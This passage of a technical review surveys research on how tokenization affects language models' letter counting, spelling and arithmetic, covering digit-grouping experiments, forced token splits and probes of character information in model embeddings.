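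Their better evidence comes from pairing English words with random strings of the same length, which they did for most tasks. The tokenizers split the random strings into shorter pieces (1.9 characters per token, against 3.2 for English). Only 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, but in 23 of those the models did better on the random strings. Length cannot explain that result, and it fits the idea that shorter tokens expose more of the letters. Random strings also differ from words in other ways, such as which letters repeat, so the comparison is not decisive.

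### What a correlation within one tokenizer leaves out

The number of tokens in a word is a crude measure of how easily a model can identify its letters. Words with more tokens are usually longer, which makes counting their letters harder. But among words of the same length, those with more tokens have shorter tokens on average, which may make counting easier. These two effects can cancel out.

GPT-4o's results on the first-occurrence task show how this might happen. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.06 with token count and −0.14 with word length. If length and token count were as closely correlated in CharBench as they are in the Spelling Bee words (0.466), the partial correlation between accuracy and token count, controlling for length, would be about 0.14. Among words of the same length, GPT-4o would then do somewhat better on those with more tokens. This is only an illustration, since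 the 0.466 comes from a different set of words, but it shows that a plain correlation near zero does not mean that tokens are irrelevant.

A more basic limitation is that every word in these studies reached the models as tokens. If tokenization lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on every word, regardless of its token count, the correlation between token count and accuracy would be zero, even though a model that read single characters would score 20 points higher. Correlations can only detect the part of the effect that varies from word to word. Measuring the rest requires changing the model's input, for example by forcing one letter per token.

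Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, made a change of this kind while keeping the tokenizer the same. They added spelling information to the input by mixing each token's usual vector with a second one, computed from the token's first 16 bytes and their order. They then trained two small models of about 0.9 billion parameters, one with the spelling information and one without, on identical data in the same order.

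Providing the spelling raised accuracy at counting a letter from 12.6 to 27.4 per cent and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3 to 16.2 per cent. Lack of access to letters was therefore an obstacle, even though token count predicts little in the other studies. There were others, because the model with the spelling still got nearly three quarters of the counts wrong. Neither model could reverse any of the words, and both usually wrote them forwards. Much larger models learn a good deal about spelling from their training text, so they may gain less from being given it.

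### Where models stand in 2026

The biggest improvement since GPT-4o has come from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SubTokenTest*, measured it on ten practical tasks that depend on single characters, such as masking digits in a phone number or reading a board game drawn in text. They kept the logic simple so that errors would mostly come from misreading characters. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 reason at length, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 do not. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

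| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a text from a log of keystrokes | 0 | 94 | 0 | 100 |
| Mask the right digits | 54 | 96 | 59 | 98 |
| Find diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 30 | 81 | 34 | 94 |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 30 | 43 | 25 | 40 |
| Align the columns of a table | 41 | 24 | 21 | 36 |

The reasoning models write the tokens out as separate characters, as the early prompters did by hand, and then work on those characters. This takes a lot of text. GPT-5 used about 11,600 tokens per Gomoku question, while GPT-4 used 470. OpenAI's o4-mini found 42 per cent of the diagonal lines on its low reasoning setting and 97 per cent on its high one, which used six times as many tokens. A tester who tried only the low setting could have concluded that o4-mini was unable to read the board.

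Ciphers and tables remained difficult. On the ciphers, 60 per cent of GPT-5's answers counted as wrong, but its answers were on average 96 per cent similar to the correct text, so many of the wrong ones were probably off by only a few characters. To align a table, the model has to plan the exact number of spaces in every row, which is as much a writing problem as a reading problem.

Reasoning doesn't help every model. Hou and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning usually did worse than the ordinary version. In Larni and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes less reliably with reasoning (89 per cent) than without it (95 per cent) when the prompt included four solved examples. The larger open models in those tests still did well on short strings. Qwen3.5-27B gave the right length for 96 per cent of strings without written reasoning.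 No model could reliably copy the passage between two given character positions in a document of a few hundred words, and the best score was under 7 per cent.

*TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seems to show a much larger gap between models and people. On its component count task, people scored 98 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 78 and OpenAI's o3 75, but these scores pool three languages, and only the English questions are about Latin letters. The Chinese questions are about the parts that make up a written character, and the Korean questions are about the letters inside a syllable block. Computers normally store a Chinese character or a Korean block as one unit, so even a model that read one character at a time would not see these parts, and tokenization cannot fully explain the errors on those questions. Across all ten English tasks, which include riddles and pictures made of dots, o3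 scored 87 per cent and people 91.

None of these letter benchmarks includes the frontier models of late 2026. The closest large study of such models is Dai and Fan's *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (2026), which uses rows of identical symbols, such as a long series of a's separated by commas. Dai and Fan tested 205 models without tools and measured the length at which each stopped giving the exact count more than half the time. The median was 50 symbols. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the best result was 627. In 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on did not change the median length, although it typically used over 200 times as many tokens.

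This is consistent with the gains in SubTokenTest. The letters of "strawberry" vary, so a model can write them down, number them and check them against the word. In a row of identical a's, a note such as "40 so far" doesn't show where in the row the model stopped counting. Few English words contain any letter more than four or five times, so a limit of 50 matters only for long strings.

Surface form affected these counts too. One frontier model could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). But when Dai and Fan tried eleven such formats on 16 models, the choice of model accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in results and the format for only 6 per cent. A different format could change a model's score severalfold, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same.

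The best evidence on how well the newest models handle letters is still indirect. GPT-6 Astra made no errors on the championship crosswords, which would hardly have been possible without reliable spelling and counting. The task is even easier for a model that can run code, since it only has to copy the word into a one-line command to get the exact count. The remaining risk is that the model answers without running the code.

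Quick answers are still sometimes wrong. Yank-Jacobs reported in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (2026) that the AI summaries in Google's search results repeatedly stated that "Google" contains P's. A few examples don't show how often such errors happen, and a search summary may come from a model that does little or no reasoning. But they are a reason to record how much reasoning a model was allowed, and which tools it had, alongside any letter-counting score.

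## Experiments that split the same text differently

An experimenter can change how a text is split into tokens and measure the effect, which correlations leave uncertain. The cleanest design is to give one model the same question in different splits and compare the answers. Only the split differs, so it must be the cause of any reliable change in the score.

This design requires feeding token IDs directly into the model. Anyone can do that with an open model, but companies such as OpenAI usually accept only text, which their tokenizer then splits in the canonical way. To change the split in those models, researchers have to add characters to the text, as early users of GPT-3 did when they put spaces between the letters of an anagram. Similarly, writing 8302080 as 8,302,080 forces a token boundary at each comma, because GPT-4's vocabulary has no token that mixes digits and commas.

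Adding commas to change how a number is split also changes the text itself, from "8302080" to "8,302,080". The commas make the input longer, which gives the model more computation. They also make the number look more like numbers in print and show where the thousands and millions begin. Any of these changes could raise the score even if the split had no effect, so studies that use separators need extra controls.

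### Grouping digits from the left and from the right

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI replaced GPT-3's irregular number tokens with a fixed rule. Every string of one, two or three digits has its own token, and the tokenizer cuts longer numbers into threes, starting from the left. People group digits from the right, so that each group stands for thousands, millions and so on. The choice matters in a sum such as 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Spaces mark the token boundaries here:

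| | From the left | From the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Answer | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

When digits are grouped from the right, each token in the answer is the sum of the matching tokens in the two numbers being added: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. In other sums, a group may also pass a carry of 1 to the group on its left.

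With grouping from the left, the three sums are 830 + 352 = 1182, 208 + 945 = 1153 and 0 + 6 = 6. Carrying the 1 from the middle sum gives 1183, 153 and 6, which are the right digits in the right order. But the answer has eight digits and the numbers being added have seven, so the tokenizer splits the answer in different places, into 118, 315 and 36. The 3 in 315 comes from the first pair of groups and the 15 from the second. The 3 in 36 comes from the second pair and the 6 from the third.

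The problem disappears when the answer has no more digits than the numbers being added. In 2302080 + 3529456 = 5831536, grouping the digits from the left splits the addends into 230 208 0 and 352 945 6 and the answer into 583 153 6, so every group lines up.

Grouping from the left also makes a token's value depend on the number's length. The token 830 stands for 8.3 million in 8302080 but 830 thousand in 830208. Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, ran into this when they built a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that groups digits in the same way. Lining numbers up by their last digit, as people do on paper, caused significant problems, which they solved by lining numbers up by their first digit instead.

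Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, measured how commas within numbers affected addition by the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, and each prompt included eight solved examples in the same format. Adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent.

### Other things the commas might have done

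To test whether familiarity explained the gain, Singh and Strouse replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs, so the model received numbers such as 8#302#080. The choice of symbol made little difference.

Two controls tested whether the extra tokens were responsible. One put separators at the boundaries of the left-hand grouping, as in 830,208,0, which adds as many tokens as the usual commas without changing the groups. The other put extra spaces around the plus and equals signs, which lengthened the prompt from 195 tokens to as many as 240, close to the 247 of the comma version. Neither raised accuracy to the level of right-hand grouping. The misplaced separators often lowered accuracy, and the model sometimes added zeros to the end of a number as if to repair it.

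These controls don't rule out the possibility that separators help a model by showing where the thousands begin, however its tokenizer groups the digits. Even an unusual separator like a hash sign gives that information when it is placed after every third digit from the right.

Changing a number's separators can also affect accuracy. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, 336 arithmetic problems in six number formats. The format 922.436,38, which is common in Europe and Latin America, was the hardest of the six, even though GPT-4o's tokenizer groups its digits the same way as those of 922,436.38. After adjusting for number length, operation and prompt, Reddy and colleagues estimated that the odds of a right answer were about a tenth of those for the 922,436.38 format.

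A full stop can mark either thousands or decimals, so a model may misread the number even if the digits are grouped conveniently. Two solved examples in the prompt improved results considerably. The eight examples that Singh and Strouse supplied may also have removed this ambiguity, which would explain why full stops did no harm in their test.

### The fourth digit

The mistakes are better evidence than the controls. Singh and Strouse wrote 1,300 more addition problems, 100 for each combination of lengths, and sorted the results by whether the answer was longer than both numbers being added. When it was, GPT-3.5 with left-hand grouping got only 33 of 400 right (8.25 per cent). In 365 of the 367 mistakes, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. In the other two, the model gave no valid answer or one of the wrong length. In the example above, GPT-3.5 would typically write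 118 and then start the next token with a digit other than 3.

These mistakes came right after the first token boundary, whereas a model that was bad at long addition in general would make mistakes in many places. They did not occur with right-hand grouping, where GPT-3.5 missed only 25 of the 1,300 sums. The number of carries had no clear effect, though more carries make addition harder for people.

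In nearly all the remaining errors, under both groupings, the last digit of a token was off by one. A carry from the next group would change that digit.

Misaligned groups are probably not the full explanation. When the answer had as many digits as at least one of the numbers, GPT-3.5 with left-hand grouping got 844 of 900 sums right, or 94 per cent. In six of the nine length combinations in this set, the two numbers have different lengths, so their groups don't line up. For example, 8302080 + 23529456 becomes 830 208 0 and 235 294 56. GPT-3.5 evidently handled this misalignment most of the time. It failed when the answer had more digits than either number, and the mechanism is unknown.

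GPT-3.5 could also correct the problem by adding commas itself. Singh and Strouse gave it solved examples that repeated the sum with commas before solving it, and accuracy rose almost to the level it reached when the question already had commas. The improvement was smaller when the examples put commas only in the answer, without repeating the question. The model could therefore regroup the digits, but it did so only when it wrote them out.

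The effect was weaker in GPT-4's June 2023 release and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presumed to be a smaller model. It also depends on the tokenizer. Qwen models use one token per digit, so there are no groups to misalign, while the newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have tokens for up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which describes another open model, cites Singh and Strouse's finding as the reason for grouping digits from the right.

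### Forced splits on twenty benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues worked with open models, so they could change the tokens without adding any characters. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. It got 36.5 per cent right when the digits were grouped from the left, as usual, and 70.2 per cent when they were grouped from the right. The text was identical, so a thousands separator cannot explain the gain.

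Llama still got three in ten questions wrong. This may be partly because it is a small model, but the way its answers were tokenized may also have contributed. Zheng and colleagues changed only the tokens of the question, and found that models generally reply in canonical tokens. If Llama did so here, the digits in its answers were still grouped from the left, and the groups often didn't match those in the question.

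Their main experiment covered 20 benchmarks, 11 of them multiple-choice and nine with short written answers, on subjects from school science to competition mathematics. Each question reached the model in three forms: the canonical split, a random split into smaller tokens, and one token per character. Zheng and colleagues then calculated how much of its canonical score each model kept. A model that falls from 80 to 60 per cent, for example, keeps 75 per cent of its score. These are the averages:

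| Model | Kept with random splits | Kept with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models kept a surprising amount of their accuracy, given that they had learned from canonical text. But the losses varied widely between tests. When the text was split into single characters, Llama fell from 68.2 to 44.2 per cent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, but only from 88.8 to 83.8 on DROP, which asks about a passage supplied with the question. The models also lost less accuracy when they wrote a short answer than when they had to pick an option immediately. One possible reason is that a model writing an answer soon has some of its own canonical text to build on. These results are for English, and the losses were often larger when Ghosh and Jyothi ran similar tests in 27 languages.

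Two small tests suggest that Llama can recognise a word split into unusual tokens but can hardly tell the unusual split from a spelling mistake. In the first, Llama had to repeat an oddly split word while correcting any typing errors, and it succeeded 92 per cent of the time. In the second, it had to choose which of two words contained a misspelling, when one was misspelled and the other was spelled correctly but oddly split. It chose correctly 56 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

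This may explain why models need instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and replies) to cope with odd splits. A base model, which has not had this training, continues the text it receives. The base version of Llama repeated oddly split words almost as well, at 91 per cent. But when Zheng and colleagues gave base models whole requests split into single characters, the models produced garbled text with words such as "haviin", as if they were continuing a text full of typing errors. An evaluator who saw only that output would underestimate how much the model had understood.

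### Tasks that improved, and one that did not

Zheng and colleagues also built three tasks on which they expected single characters to help Llama. The table shows the results for these tasks and for the large sums.

| Task | Questions | Canonical split | New split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 1,001 | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Write words whose initials spell a given string | 3,594 | 49.7% | 57.4% |
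| Choose the right description of a piece of code | 4,800 | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 1,000 | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The letter and acronym tasks depend on spelling. The gain on code is harder to explain, because understanding what a program does should depend little on individual letters. Zheng and colleagues suggest that single characters give the model a more direct view of how the text is written, but the score alone cannot confirm that.

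By contrast, splitting text into single characters lowered scores on CUTE, one of the 20 benchmarks. Llama fell from 68.0 to 52.7 per cent, Qwen from 70.0 to 61.2 and OLMo from 55.3 to 49.6. CUTE tests whether models can manipulate the spelling and structure of text, so one might have expected single characters to help more there than on any other benchmark.

Part of the reason is that CUTE also includes tasks on whole words and sentences. Seeing individual letters doesn't help a model rearrange the words of a sentence, and the model first has to work out which characters belong together. The instructions were also split, which makes every task somewhat harder to read. Split instructions cannot be the whole explanation, since the letter-counting task had them too and Llama improved there.

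Comparing each model's drop in score on CUTE with its average drop gives a rough idea of whether visible letters helped. Llama kept 78 per cent of its CUTE score, close to its average of 79 per cent across all benchmarks, so there is no sign of a benefit. OLMo kept 90 per cent on CUTE but only 62 per cent on average, so visible letters may have offset much of its usual drop. Scoring CUTE's letter tasks and word tasks separately would test this better.

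### Conflicting results on counting letters

Two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about whether tokenization explains errors in counting letters. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, gave GPT-4o mini random strings of a's and b's and asked it to count one of the letters. They generated 1,000 strings for each range of lengths and wrote each string in four ways. In plain strings, the tokenizer usually merges two to four letters into one token. When spaces or commas separate the letters, each letter falls in a different token, but that token often includes a space as well. When the letters are in quotation marks and separated by commas, each letter has a token to itself.

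For each format, the model either gave only the result or followed instructions to go through the string and write down a running count. These are the percentages of correct counts for the letter a:

| Format | 10–20 letters, result only | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, result only | 30–40 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abbab | 30 | 46 | 6 | 2 |
| a b b a b | 46 | 58 | 8 | 11 |
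| a, b, b, a, b | 56 | 55 | 10 | 28 |
| "a", "b", "b", "a", "b" | 51 | 97 | 8 | 56 |

On the longer strings, isolating the letters or keeping a running count barely improved accuracy by itself, but using both raised it to 56 per cent. In one published transcript with a plain string, GPT-4o mini made an error when copying the letters out of the tokens. It listed only two of the three consecutive a's near the end of the string, then counted its list correctly and reported 5 instead of 6.

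Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better overall but also improved with separators. On long strings, commas raised its score from 51 to 91 per cent. With quotation marks it reached 87 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the longer list made its written reasoning too long.

Besides isolating letters, separators may lead the model to take one item at a time, since a list in quotation marks is formatted item by item and looks like computer code. Accuracy also varied by letter when the split was the same. On long strings in quotation marks, GPT-4o mini counted b's correctly 71 per cent of the time and a's in the same strings 56 per cent of the time.

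Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, asked GPT-4o and eight smaller open models how many times a given letter occurs in each of 500 English words. They put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, and in a further test they forced only the word into single-character tokens. Neither method consistently improved accuracy, and some models did worse. Written reasoning helped greatly and brought GPT-4o close to 100 per cent accuracy. They concluded that tokenization was not the cause of the failures.

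The letter-counting test by Zheng and colleagues makes a useful third case, because it also used forced tokens but found a gain.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Xu and Ma | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Random strings of two letters | Ordinary English words | Strings of 5–10 letters that are single tokens in Llama's vocabulary |
| Letter to count | Either of the two | One chosen at random from the word | The most common one in the string |
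| Models | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, eight open models of 7–16 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Change of split | Separators | Separators, or forced tokens for the word | Forced tokens for the whole question |
| Result | Large gain, mostly with a running count | No consistent gain | Gain of 7 points |

Much of the conflict is over how to interpret the effect of written reasoning. Xu and Ma treat its success as evidence against tokenization as the cause of counting errors, but reasoning also changes the tokens. In one of their examples, Llama 3 first answered that "confusable" has two a's. When it reasoned step by step, it wrote the word as c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e and correctly counted one. This spelling separated letters that the tokenizer had merged, so one would expect the improvement if merged letters were part of the problem.

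The separators in Xu and Ma's questions also gave the model separate letters, but the questions didn't ask for a step-by-step count. Zhang and colleagues' results for long strings show that separate letters may be of little use without such a count. A model may also fail to carry out the steps. Hou and colleagues found that even DeepSeek-R1 sometimes got stuck in a loop while breaking up one row of a game board.

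On strings of 10 to 20 letters, separators raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 30 to as much as 56 per cent, even when it gave only the result. Xu and Ma used mostly shorter words, yet the models they tested showed no similar gain, a difference that remains unresolved.

The choice of test words may account for some of the difference. The correct answers in Xu and Ma's test averaged 1.22, so at least 78 per cent of them were 1. A program that always answered "1" would have beaten most of the models. Llama 3 scored 34.6 per cent, so many of its errors must have come from giving a higher number when the letter occurred only once. In such a test, a shift in the number a model tends to guess could easily hide a change in its ability to count. Random strings with widely varying answers don't have this weakness.

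Models may also have learned to spell common words from their canonical tokenization, which they can't have done for random strings of a's and b's. Splitting a familiar word differently can then remove a useful cue. Splitting can help most when a string is a single token, as every string in Zheng and colleagues' test was, whereas many of Xu and Ma's words probably consisted of several tokens already.

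Wording adds further uncertainty. In Xu and Ma's study, Llama 3's score ranged from 22 to 55 per cent across six phrasings of the same question. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their detailed counting instructions with a general request to think step by step, GPT-4o mini's accuracy at counting a's dropped from 56 to 35 per cent on long strings in quotation marks.

Xu and Ma also note that no single change to the words helped all the models. This is a demanding test of the tokenization explanation, because a change that helped only some models would fail it. Their results show that separating letters is not enough to make small models count reliably, but they leave open whether merging letters makes counting harder. Settling this would require testing the same models on both words and random strings, with forced splits and with and without a running count.

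### What a gain proves, and what no gain leaves open

If a model scores higher when the same text is split into different tokens, it must have some ability that the canonical split prevented it from using, and its canonical score underestimated that ability. The gain is a minimum estimate of the shortfall, because another split might work better still. Llama scored 36.5 per cent on large sums with the canonical split and 70.2 per cent with a different one, so the first score underestimated its arithmetic, and the second may too.

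An experimenter who tries a hundred splits and reports the best one will probably pick a lucky result, so the chosen split should be tested on a fresh set of questions. If the experimenter added separators, a gain still shows that the model could do more than the original split showed, but the separators may have helped in some way other than by changing the split.

The absence of a gain proves much less, because a new split has two opposite effects. It may expose useful letters or digits, but it also gives the model an input unlike almost anything in its training. The experiment measures only the difference:

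change in score = benefit of the new split − cost of its unfamiliarity.

A result of zero could mean that neither effect exists or that both are large and cancel out. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama lost an average of about 21 per cent of its score on ordinary benchmarks when it received single characters. The same proportional loss would have lowered its letter-counting score from 66.5 to about 53 per cent, but the score rose to 73.5. The benefit of seeing the letters may therefore have been closer to 20 points than to the observed 7. This is only an illustration, since the harm from an unfamiliar split differs widely between tasks.

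Other evidence confirms that models don't treat all splits of a text as equivalent. In *Say Anything but This* (2026), models asked to replace a word sometimes produced the same word in different tokens, as though they had made a change. Ghosh and Jyothi made models less sensitive to the split by fine-tuning them on text with varied tokenizations.

An experimenter can estimate how much the new split lowers scores in general by applying it to similar questions that don't depend on letters. If the score on those questions falls by 15 points while the score on letter questions stays level, the new split probably helped with the letters. If both scores fall by 15 points, that suggests it didn't help.

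Even this comparison has a limit, because the model learned only from canonical tokens. It may have memorised facts about whole tokens instead of learning to work with letters, and changing the input at test time can't give it that skill. Finding out whether it would have learned the skill with a different tokenizer requires training new models.

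## What models know about the letters inside a token

A model may fail a question about letters because it never learned the spelling, or because it learned it but doesn't use it. A better prompt can help in the second case, but in the first it can help only by supplying the letters. Wrong answers look the same either way, so to tell the two cases apart, researchers have trained small models under controlled conditions and examined the internal values, or activations, of larger ones.

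### How spelling gets into a token

Text still contains clues to spelling after a tokenizer has cut it up. One clue is that the same word arrives in different pieces. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, list what a GPT tokenizer does with "dictionary":

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| dictionary, after a space | dictionary |
| dictionary, no space | d + ictionary |
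| dictionaries, after a space | diction + aries |
| dictionaries, no space | d + iction + aries |
| dicionary (typing error), no space | d + icion + ary |

Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a single word can have over 200 different splits into tokens in a large sample of training text, counting plurals, typing errors and other variants. Capital letters produce further splits, and some texts spell words out letter by letter. A model predicts text better if it treats all of these as forms of one word. It could memorise each split, but knowing the letters also lets it recognise splits it hasn't seen before.

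To test the idea, they trained simple word vectors and split some of the training words at random. They then used a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of a token from its vector, in this case whether the token contains a given letter. The probe scored 63.2 out of 100 with ordinary splits, compared with about 50 for guessing. Randomly splitting 5 per cent of the words raised the score to 66.0, but randomly splitting half of them lowered it to 62.3, probably because each token then appeared too rarely in a small corpus.

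Grammar is another clue to a token's letters. About 12 per cent of English words contain a "y", but 85 per cent of adverbs do, so if a token's vector marks it as an adverb, the token probably contains a "y". Grammar can't be the main source of the information about letters, because a probe given only grammatical categories and types of name scored at most 61, well below the score of a probe given the vectors of GPT-J, an open language model.

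Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, separated the clues by training a small 12-layer model on altered text. In one version, each vocabulary item had a fixed random spelling, so that "she" always became "wij". In another, every letter changed at random each time. These are the probe's accuracies, where guessing gives 50 per cent:

| Training text | Split by BPE | Whole words as tokens |
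|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| Fixed random spellings | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| Random letters throughout | 58.2 | 50.0 |

The fixed random spellings break the link between form and meaning found in words like "slip", "slide" and "slope", and most of the letter knowledge disappears with it. The bottom row is more surprising, because random letters give no clue to their neighbours. The clue comes from the order of the merges. If BPE merges b+c early, the two letters usually end up inside one token, so a token ending in b is seldom followed by one starting with c. Which tokens appear side by side then depends on their letters. With an artificial set of merge rules, the probe reached 62.4 per cent on random text. When Sato and Sasano swapped the tokens for random ones of the same length, it fell to 50.1 per cent.

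They also cut ordinary English into three-letter pieces, so that "enterprise" became ent+erp+ris+e. The probe scored at chance (50.1) on pieces that start a word but 80.3 on later pieces, because English spelling limits what can follow "ent". Tokenization therefore hides letters but leaves traces of them, at least in a small model of English.

### Why letter skills come late

*The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) argues that the signal is nevertheless so weak that models learn spelling slowly. The argument uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let W be a word, C its letters and X the text around it.

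1. A word fixes its spelling, so W reveals everything about C.
2. The model receives a token number instead of C, so it has to learn the letters from X.
3. Writers seldom mention the letters in a word, because readers can see them.
4. X therefore reveals almost nothing about C, and the model has to piece the spelling together from rare hints.

In symbols, I(W;C) is high while the value in the training text, Î(X;C), is close to zero. Taken literally, the claim about Î(X;C) is too strong. If words and spellings match one to one, a context that helps predict a word helps just as much to predict its letters. However, text that pairs a token with its letters is scarce. This weaker claim is enough to support the prediction Cosma and colleagues tested, that letter skills come late, and later still when there are more tokens to learn.

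Researchers trained models with 10 million parameters on 19 artificial tasks. Seven involved whole words, such as reversing their order. Twelve involved letters, such as deleting every "r" or reversing each word, but none involved counting. The words were random strings of four, six or eight letters, and each was a single token. When a task changed a word, the result no longer matched any token and was split into single letters, which gave the model hints about the spelling of the original token.

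Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. Larger vocabularies and longer tokens delayed the rise, and wider models brought it forward. So did a small added module that let each token draw on its own letters. The table gives the number of training steps before the letter skills appeared, for words of four letters:

| Vocabulary | Letter module | 10 million parameters | 45 million | 150 million |
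|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | no | over 750,000 | 180,000 | 81,000 |
| 8,192 | yes | 77,000 | 53,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | no | over 750,000 | 260,000 | 110,000 |
| 16,384 | yes | 110,000 | 53,000 | 45,000 |

Cosma and colleagues explain the timing with percolation theory, which describes how a network suddenly becomes connected as links accumulate, in this case links between tokens and letters. The theory predicts a delay proportional to √(V × K), where V is the vocabulary size and K is the number of letters per token. Doubling the vocabulary should therefore lengthen the delay by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. In the table, the factors without the module are close to this prediction, at 1.44 for the 45-million-parameter model and 1.36 for the largest.

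The scoring may account for some of the suddenness. Each input had 16 words, and an answer counted only if the whole output was right. A model that independently reversed each word correctly 70 per cent of the time would get 0.3 per cent of such sentences right. At 90 per cent per word it would get 19 per cent right, and at 95 per cent it would get 44 per cent. Steady progress on single words would therefore look like a jump. Cosma and colleagues accept that exact matching affects the curves, but cite earlier work in which the curves for less strict measures bent at the same point.

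The model without the module never learned the letter tasks on Wikipedia sentences with the GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 tokenizers. Commercial models are thousands of times larger and learn to spell, so the experiment is better evidence about the order in which models learn skills than about what they can eventually do.

### Training on varied splits

In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) trained models of 50 million parameters on the same web text, split into tokens in different ways. One model received canonical tokens. For another, a program repeatedly picked a token at random and tried to replace it with two smaller tokens from the same vocabulary, making one attempt for every ten tokens in the text. The two models did about equally well on standard language benchmarks.

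Sims and colleagues then gave both models identical further training on letter questions, all in canonical tokens, such as which of four words contains "ec" or has the most n's. The model trained on varied splits soon answered almost perfectly, while the other never reached high accuracy. The gain also appeared in a model with 275 million parameters. In a separate test on addition, the model trained on varied splits was nearly perfect, even when the digits were split in ways absent from its training data.

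This is good evidence that the ordinary model lacked something, because training on the test questions themselves failed to elicit the skill. But closing the gap took little extra training. After 30,000 ordinary training steps, 2,000 more with varied splits were enough for near-perfect results on the letter questions, while 2,000 more with canonical splits were not.

It is less clear whether knowing how tokens are spelled helps a model with tasks that don't involve letters. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, started a model with vectors that encoded each token's spelling, but an ordinary model caught up at predicting missing words within 1,000 training steps. Rabe and colleagues, however, found consistent gains on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection with spelling. The results may differ because Rabe and colleagues supplied the letters throughout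 training, while Itzhak and Levy supplied them only at the start.

### Spelling out a single token

Models of ordinary size learn to spell. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) asked four open models of about 7 billion parameters to spell out single tokens of five or more letters, after showing them three solved examples. LLaMA 3 8B spelled 94.4 per cent of its tokens correctly, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9 per cent. All four models got the first letter right more than 94 per cent of the time. Accuracy declined with each position but was still above 70 per cent at the fifth letter.

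Hiraoka and Inui next looked for the letters in the embedding, the token's initial vector. For the three models with large vocabularies, a probe could read the first letter from it with over 80 per cent accuracy, but did worse at each later position. For Amber, even the first letter was hard to read. The models themselves spelled much more accurately than the probe, so the embedding can't fully explain how they spell.

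Deeper in the network, the probe's accuracy rose sharply at one layer, which in LLaMA 3 8B was a little under halfway through. In three of the four models, this layer also drew most heavily on the token being spelled. However, part of the rise can be explained more simply, because the probe read the activations just before each letter, when the model had already written the earlier ones. After "t o k", the model can guess the next letter well with little knowledge of the token, and in the last layers it is already preparing its output.

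Hiraoka and Inui conclude that models learn to spell words forwards as a routine, which may not carry over to reversing a word or inserting a letter. ChatGPT could spell "riedenheit" but not reverse it, which fits that view.

### What a probe can and cannot establish

A probe is itself a trained model, and it can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the information it is meant to detect. Itzhak and Levy's probe had to spell whole tokens that it was not trained on. It spelled 32.9 per cent of them correctly from GPT-2's embeddings and none from random vectors, so the embeddings do contain spelling information. But when they removed close relatives of the test words from the probe's training set, such as "diver" when the test word was "diving", its accuracy fell by about half, to 16.5 per cent.

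Token length is another shortcut. A probe can do well by detecting it, because a ten-letter token is far more likely to contain an "e" than a three-letter one. When Sato and Sasano matched the lengths of tokens with and without each letter, the probe's accuracy for GPT-J fell from 88 to 84 per cent.

*Character Information in Language Models*, the 2026 study that subtracts what such shortcuts alone would achieve, applied its probes to 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. It first placed each word in a sentence with no question about it: 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' In all 16 models, probes on the word's own tokens identified its first, last and most frequent letters better than the shortcuts could. About 70 per cent of this signal was already in the embedding. The share was 73 per cent for the last letter and 82 per cent for the most frequent letter, but only a little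 over half for the first letter.

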